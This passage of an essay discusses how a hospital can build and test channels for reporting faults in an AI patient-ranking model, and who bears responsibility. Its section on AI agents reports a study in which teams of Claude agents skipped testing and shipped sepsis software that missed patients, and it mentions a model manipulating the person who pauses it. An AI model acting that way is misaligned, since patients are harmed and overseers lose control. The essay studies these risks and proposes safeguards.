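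The hospital should therefore agree on the rest of the channel when it buys the model, while it still has some bargaining power. The contract could name a technical contact at the developer and set a deadline for written replies. It could also require the developer to report accuracy separately for dialysis patients and let the hospital suspend part of the model without paying a penalty. The hospital and the developer need to settle in advance how they will share patient data, or lawyers may spend weeks on it after a fault appears.

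The hospital should send the cases themselves, with each patient's rank, blood results and later condition, because one hospital can rarely prove a fault alone. Suppose the model normally ranks 20% of seriously ill patients too low, but this month it ranked three of the hospital's four seriously ill dialysis patients too low. A result at least that bad would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But if the hospital has 20 patient groups of that size, there is a 42% chance that at least one would look that bad in any given month, even if the model had no fault specific to any group.

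A developer that supplies 20 such hospitals could check 80 cases. If the model had ranked 48 of them too low, when the developer would expect about 16, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. So even if the nurse's three cases were inconclusive at her hospital, they could lead the developer to confirm the problem within days.

Once the developer has a correction, the analyst should run the nurse's cases through the new version before staff use the ranking for dialysis patients again. The EU's trading rules require firms to record what changed in their software, when, and who made and approved the change. A hospital with similar records could tell whether a later update brought back the fault. The developer's reply should also go to the nurse, who is well placed to notice if the correction fails.

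### Drills and planted faults

Even after writing all of this down, a hospital could find in an emergency that the only person who can suspend the ranking is on holiday. Pause drills can reveal such problems with little effort. An organizer asks a night-shift nurse to suspend the ranking for a fictional group of patients, then measures how long it takes for the ranking to stop, the replacement to start and the analyst to answer. The drill should use a copy of the system so that it cannot affect real patients.

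Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent in the CRITIC system, which the US government created in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. The first-year improvement shows that a dedicated channel can save hours, but not that officials made better decisions with the extra time.

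Drills test only the later steps, because the organizer tells the nurse about the problem. To test whether staff notice and report problems, the hospital can plant faults. For example, an analyst could alter a copy of the model so that it ranks patients with diabetes too low, and nurses could use that copy in a training session based on old cases. Staff should know that the hospital sometimes does this, but not when, and nobody should face discipline for missing a planted fault. The organizers would track whether staff noticed each fault, reported it, got the report to the right person, judged it correctly and corrected the copy in time.

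A few planted faults can reveal a serious weakness but cannot measure performance precisely. If staff corrected none of five, the hospital would have good reason to worry, because a channel that corrects half of all faults would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time. If they corrected 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Knowing the step where each attempt failed may be more useful than knowing the total. If nurses noticed 16 of 20 faults but reported only eight, more training in spotting faults would not help much.

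Test reports can show whether the people who judge concerns respond to the evidence. Unlike the invented inquiries to corporate hotlines, these reports can include something to investigate, such as case files from old records. Suppose the hospital gives the chief medical officer's staff ten files with a real fault and ten with an innocent explanation, and the staff accept eight of the files with a real fault and three of the others. If they had accepted 11 files at random, the chance of including eight or more with a real fault would have been only about 3%.

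The organizers could also put a nurse's name on half of the files and a senior doctor's on the other half. If the staff accepted the doctor's files more often despite equally good evidence, they would be responding to rank.

### Measuring results

Counts of reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret because, as with corporate hotlines, a rise can mean either that there are more problems or that staff report more of them. Planting faults, which software testers call error seeding, can help to separate the two. If staff report 40% of the planted faults and also report 12 real ones, the hospital can estimate that its systems have about 30 real faults in all (12 divided by 0.4).

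Suppose real reports fall to six the next year. If staff still report 40% of planted faults, the estimate falls to 15, and the systems have probably improved. If staff now report only 20%, the estimate is still 30, and they are probably speaking up less. These estimates are rough because planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones. If staff were half as likely to report a real fault as a planted one, the first year would have had 60 real faults instead of 30. But the comparison between years still works if that ratio stays about the same.

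Average response times can also mislead by leaving out unanswered concerns. Suppose the hospital answers six of ten concerns in an average of two days and has left the other four unanswered for two months. Its average response time would still be two days. The hospital would do better to publish the share of concerns answered by the deadline and the age of the oldest unanswered one.

The share of concerns that lead to a system change comes closest to measuring whether the channel serves its purpose. A higher share is not always better, because some concerns are mistaken. The hospital also needs to know how many sound concerns it rejected. Suppose staff raise 40 concerns and ten lead to a change. An outside reviewer checks ten of the 30 rejected concerns and finds that three were sound, which suggests that about nine of the 30 were. Even if all ten changes were justified, the hospital would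 have acted on only about ten of 19 sound concerns, or 53%.

An organization should count overrides separately from resolved concerns. If the ward doctor overrides the model by seeing dialysis patients first, the hospital should not record the nurse's concern as resolved until someone has changed the model or restricted its use.

### When AI agents do the work

Some of the staff in this design may soon work alongside AI agents or hand tasks to them. A developer might use a team of agents to build or repair the model, and the hospital might use one to search its override records. Dividing work among agents can leave nobody responsible for the safety of the whole system, as it can with people.

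Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this on a task close to the hospital example. They asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model worked either alone or as a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missing sick patients and overspending.

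The teams usually chose to miss more patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for the two next most capable models, and five points or less for the other two. But on a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Therefore, neither testing one agent nor testing the team on a different task predicts how a team of the same agents will behave.

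Across the five models, a single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases on the sepsis task than a team's. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap was four points.

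This is good evidence, with two weaknesses. First, another Claude model identified these behaviours in the transcripts, and it had information about how well the software had performed. That could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Second, the behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news recommender.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, and requiring programmers to escalate concerns to the manager. None of these reliably helped. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Escalation may have failed because it starts only after someone notices a problem, and the programmers often never ran the whole system.

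Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished software met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Having the manager write safety requirements for the whole system raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious. Doing both raised it by 32 points. The combination was also the most reliable approach on the news recommender, although the team built on one model still scored eight points below a single agent.

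The lead ran on the same model as its teammates, so it probably did not have better judgement, but it was responsible for the whole system and had the power to change it. The hospital's nurse and chief medical officer each have only part of that combination. The experiment used only Claude models, so it cannot show that people would respond the same way, but it is a good reason to name a safety lead in any team of agents that works on the ranking.

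An agent that finds a fault may also need to tell a person. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says some models working inside the company have direct ways to escalate concerns. A hospital would have to set up its own route. The simplest would let an agent add a concern, with the relevant cases attached, to the list the analyst already checks.

The main difficulty would be the number of concerns. An agent that checked 200 groups of patients every night, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise about 60 false concerns a month, which could make the nurse's easy to miss. The hospital could have the agent report only patterns that last for several nights, and count its concerns separately from those of staff.

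Agents also need limits on how they can affect a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse would bar the person who carries out pauses from interacting with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate them. Although a hospital's agent is unlikely to be that dangerous, the hospital could still let it request a suspension but not lift one.

Teams of agents are much easier to test than hospital staff. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. A hospital or developer could plant the dialysis fault in a copy of the system, run its team of agents 30 times, and count how often a concern reached a person. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or gave the team a different kind of task.

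## Whose reasons should a channel carry, and who is responsible for the result?

A channel can carry bad objections as well as good ones. Suppose a senior surgeon complains that the hospital's model ranks his patients too low. The chief medical officer would rather not argue with him, so she has the developer move them up, although they are no sicker than the other patients. A member has changed what the system does without having a good reason.

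### Good reasons and actual motives

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that theories of meaningful human control have blurred the difference between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone notices it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

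Several writers had described the reasons a system should track as intentions, plans, or anything else that explains behaviour. Veluwenkamp objects that this misses the point of the theory of responsibility they rely on. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she cannot act on the facts that count against taking it, which are normative reasons. If control over one's own actions requires responding to normative reasons, a theory of control over machines that borrows this idea should require the same. Someone could still build a theory on motivating reasons, but would have to defend it differently.

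People who judge objections should therefore look at the evidence and mostly ignore the motive. A nurse who complains about the model because she dislikes the developer's sales staff may still be right about dialysis patients. Her motive matters only if the hospital has to take her word for something it cannot check.

People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida is about the weather, or about what the facts are reasons for. If the nurse has misread two blood results, the analyst can show her the records. But suppose a doctor thinks patients who skip dialysis sessions deserve less attention, and objects that the model gives them too much priority. His facts may be correct, so someone has to argue with him about what the hospital owes its patients.

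Kozlovski doubts that a system should always put normative reasons first. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One reply is that the passenger's right to choose his destination is itself a normative reason to take him there. Similarly, a patient's refusal of an examination is a reason not to examine them, even if the staff think the refusal foolish. The surgeon's wish is different because he has no right to decide other patients' places in the queue.

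### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Suppose the developer offers two corrected versions of the model. Each year, version A would delay care for two seriously ill dialysis patients and nine other patients, and version B for six dialysis patients and four others. Version B would cause fewer delays overall, but version A would bring the dialysis patients' risk closer to everyone else's. The staff may agree on these numbers and still disagree about which version to use.

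Being undecided between the two versions is not a reason to call them equally good and toss a coin. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved version B, with one delay fewer, would have to be better than version A, yet many people would still be undecided. Kozlovski calls such cases "reasons underdetermination", meaning that the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equal. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose example is the choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and he thinks such cases are common.

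A ranking model has to put every patient somewhere on the list, so its developers settle such questions when they choose its weights, perhaps without noticing. Kozlovski is sceptical of the resulting precision. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. A program could score deterrence, reconciliation and the soldiers' grievances, then calculate the best response, but he thinks it would be absurd to trust the answer. Explicit weights still have the advantage that a nurse can see them and object to them.

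Philosophers have proposed at least two ways to choose in such cases. One is to pick a more precise meaning for a vague standard. The hospital could decide that "better" means fewer delays overall, which favours version B, though another meaning would be just as legitimate. The other, from Ruth Chang, is to make a commitment that creates a new reason. The hospital might commit to protecting patients whose illness the model has trouble recognizing, which would give it more reason to choose version A. This second method is easier to accept for someone choosing a career than for a hospital, whose commitment would affect patients who had no part in making it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either method would work for automated systems.

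When members disagree, a fair procedure can rule out options that rest on a factual mistake or prejudice, let both sides present their evidence, and give the decision to someone with no personal stake in it. But it cannot make the chosen version the best one, so if the chief medical officer picks version B, she should not tell the nurse who wanted version A that wanting it was a mistake.

The chief medical officer also owes a fuller explanation than usual. Kozlovski gives the example of a program that recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant and cites only age. The doctor still can't explain the choice, because other facts favour the other patient. The chief medical officer should say that both versions were acceptable, describe the trade-off, and record who made the choice. Otherwise staff who see good reasons on both sides may defer to the software, as Kozlovski fears.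 The hospital should also be careful when it asks an outside reviewer how many rejected concerns were sound, because neither "sound" nor "unsound" would be accurate in a case like this.

### Does a channel show who is responsible?

Some supporters of meaningful human control hoped that tracking would also identify who is responsible. On this view, if a car follows its driver's intentions, the driver is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp points out that normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. According to classical utilitarianism, for example, everyone has the same moral reason to prevent suffering. The danger to dialysis patients would then be a reason for the nurse, the analyst and the chief medical officer alike, so a model's response to it wouldn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to identify who is responsible, by asking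 who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

Baum and colleagues reply that roles attach reasons to particular people. Everyone may have some reason to care about a student, but the student's supervisor has a duty to make time for supervision. They accept that this helps only where somebody holds such a role. In the hospital, the roles are fairly clear. The nurse should report what she sees, and the chief medical officer should decide what to do about it. But the hospital assigns these roles, and it could give someone a duty they have no means of carrying out.

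Baum and colleagues also distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. A person is answerable for a harm if others can fairly demand an explanation. Blame is appropriate only if the person can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. In their view, someone who puts an AI agent to work must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they took every reasonable precaution, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. They reject the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others.

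They developed this account for one person supervising AI agents, and say that applying it to institutions would take more work. Still, the point about the pie seems to hold for the hospital, where giving the nurse a way to object does not make the chief medical officer or the developer any less responsible.

### A company that closes its channels

Many philosophers think an organization can itself be responsible, over and above its members, as people often say of BP after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan, 2022) tries to solve a problem this creates. An organization counts as a moral agent only if it can grasp moral reasons, connect them to its evidence, and control its actions accordingly. These abilities depend on its structure, which it can change. If it destroys one of these abilities, it seems to escape blame for whatever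 it does next, much as people escape blame for what they do under hypnosis.

De Haan describes three ways this could happen. An organization could ban moral considerations from its decision-making. It could reorganize so that evidence from the staff who do the work no longer reaches the people who decide. Or it could send every moral concern to an ethics unit that has no influence over what the organization does. Any of these could happen by accident or by design.

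His solution begins with a man who hypnotizes himself into robbing a bank and fatally shoots a teller while hypnotized. Nobody can reason with him during the robbery, but once he recovers, people can rightly blame him for both the robbery and the killing because he caused his own condition. Organizations likewise have a duty to maintain their ability to respond to moral reasons. If they neglect this duty, they become responsible for the resulting harm once they regain that ability. An organization can always regain it because its structure can change back, whereas a person might damage their mind permanently.

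Suppose the company that developed the hospital's model closes its hotline in January, disbands its safety team, and sends all complaints to a contractor who is allowed only to file them. In March the model harms patients. De Haan's problem would not arise for most companies, because an engineer could still email the chief executive. De Haan counts such informal routes, so the company could still respond to moral reasons and would be to blame in March for failing to do so.

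The company would be exempt in March only if the reorganization had cut off practically every route. If a regulator then forced the company to restore them in June, it would become responsible in June for the harm it did in March. The executives who ordered the reorganization could be personally to blame from the start. If the routes had disappeared gradually and by accident, de Haan would call this negligence, which might reduce the company's blame but not what it is responsible for.

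This seems to reward a company for never reopening its channels. De Haan answers that outsiders can force it to, but this depends on some outsider having the power. A company that is exempt from blame can still be controlled. De Haan accepts that people should treat an agent that cannot respond to moral reasons as something to manage or restrain. A company that claimed it could no longer take in warnings would therefore give the regulator a strong reason to take its model off the market.

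De Haan's distinction between structure and culture is less convincing. He imagines an investment firm that demotes or fires anyone who raises a moral concern. In his view, the firm is still a moral agent because its members could stop punishing each other. But members can usually repeal a bad rule too, so it is unclear why a rule should exempt an organization from responsibility when a culture of fear does not. He could reply that being able to regain an ability is different from having it, just as someone who could learn Japanese does not yet speak it. Either way, a company cannot permanently escape responsibility by closing its channels.

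The hospital in its original state is a more ordinary case. It could respond to moral reasons in general but had no channel for reporting this particular fault. De Haan would treat that as a possible excuse, but the excuse is weak if the hospital bought the model without deciding who should hear about its mistakes.

### Blame for the person who could have objected

A channel can also make it easier to blame an organization's lowest-ranking members. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person closest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, takes the blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation.

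One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, is a harder case. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that the system left them poorly placed to use it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning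 started again. The pilots made a serious mistake, but it would be unfair to judge them as if the aircraft had given them clear information.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The public mostly blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became widely known almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Her cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, but a few famous accidents are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

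These cases suggest that blaming a member for staying silent is fair only if the member had enough knowledge, power and protection. Knowledge means that the nurse noticed the fault, or that a careful colleague with the same information would have. The hospital can check what colleagues would have noticed by showing other nurses the same cases without revealing what happened to the patients. If only one in five notices anything wrong, the hospital should not blame her for missing the fault.

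Power means that objecting had a reasonable chance of making a difference. Under the illustrative probabilities for the hospital's original channel, a nurse who spoke up had about a 29% chance of getting the fault corrected in time. That is enough to justify a five-minute report, so a nurse who knew about the danger and said nothing might deserve some criticism. But her silence took away only that 29% chance, and the people who ran such a poor channel should be held responsible for the rest. She would bear much more responsibility if she could have suspended the ranking herself.

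Protection concerns what she would have risked by speaking up. A person threatened with dismissal is still able to speak, as de Haan's investment firm shows, but the threat can make it unreasonable to expect her to. How much risk she should accept depends on the danger she would be reporting. Most people would expect a nurse to put up with an awkward conversation to protect a patient, but not to lose her job over a slight doubt.

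If an organization gives its staff a duty to object without meeting these conditions, it can create a crumple zone, much as some companies use stop-work pledges against their workers. Before managers blame a nurse for not objecting, they should have to show that she could have recognized the fault, that the channel worked, and that colleagues who had used it did not suffer for it.

### People outside the organization

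The patients have more at stake than the staff, but a channel for members carries patients' reasons only if a member raises them. If Veluwenkamp is right, the danger to a patient is a reason to change the model whether or not anyone on the staff cares about it. A hospital could respond promptly to every staff objection and still fail patients whose concerns no one raised. Patients may also notice things that staff miss. For example, a dialysis patient who has stayed on several wards might realize that they are always among the last to be seen.

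Baum and colleagues argue that when a system harms the people its oversight is meant to protect, those people can demand an answer. In their example of an AI secretary, a student who missed out on supervision is entitled to an explanation even if the research leader can't reconstruct why the software declined the meeting. To use this right, people need an institution that recognizes it and the resources to pursue it. Robodebt's victims could appeal, but some needed years-old payslips to prove their case.

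The hospital could begin by telling patients that a model helps decide when staff see them. Patients and relatives could report concerns to the patient-safety officer, who would add the concerns to the analyst's list and make sure each person got a reply in plain language. Letting any patient suspend the ranking would be harder to justify, because nearly every patient has a reason to want a higher place and few can see how ill the others are. A nurse or doctor who found a patient's report convincing could suspend the ranking on the patient's behalf.

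The patients who would move down the list after a correction are harder to include. They can't object, because nobody knows yet who they will be. Someone on the appeal panel could speak for them, and the analyst could estimate how many patients each version of the model would delay.

Outsiders have an especially strong claim to be heard when the reasons do not settle the matter. Doctors and analysts know more than patients about how many delays versions A and B would cause, but not about whether sparing four dialysis patients a delay is worth delaying five other people.
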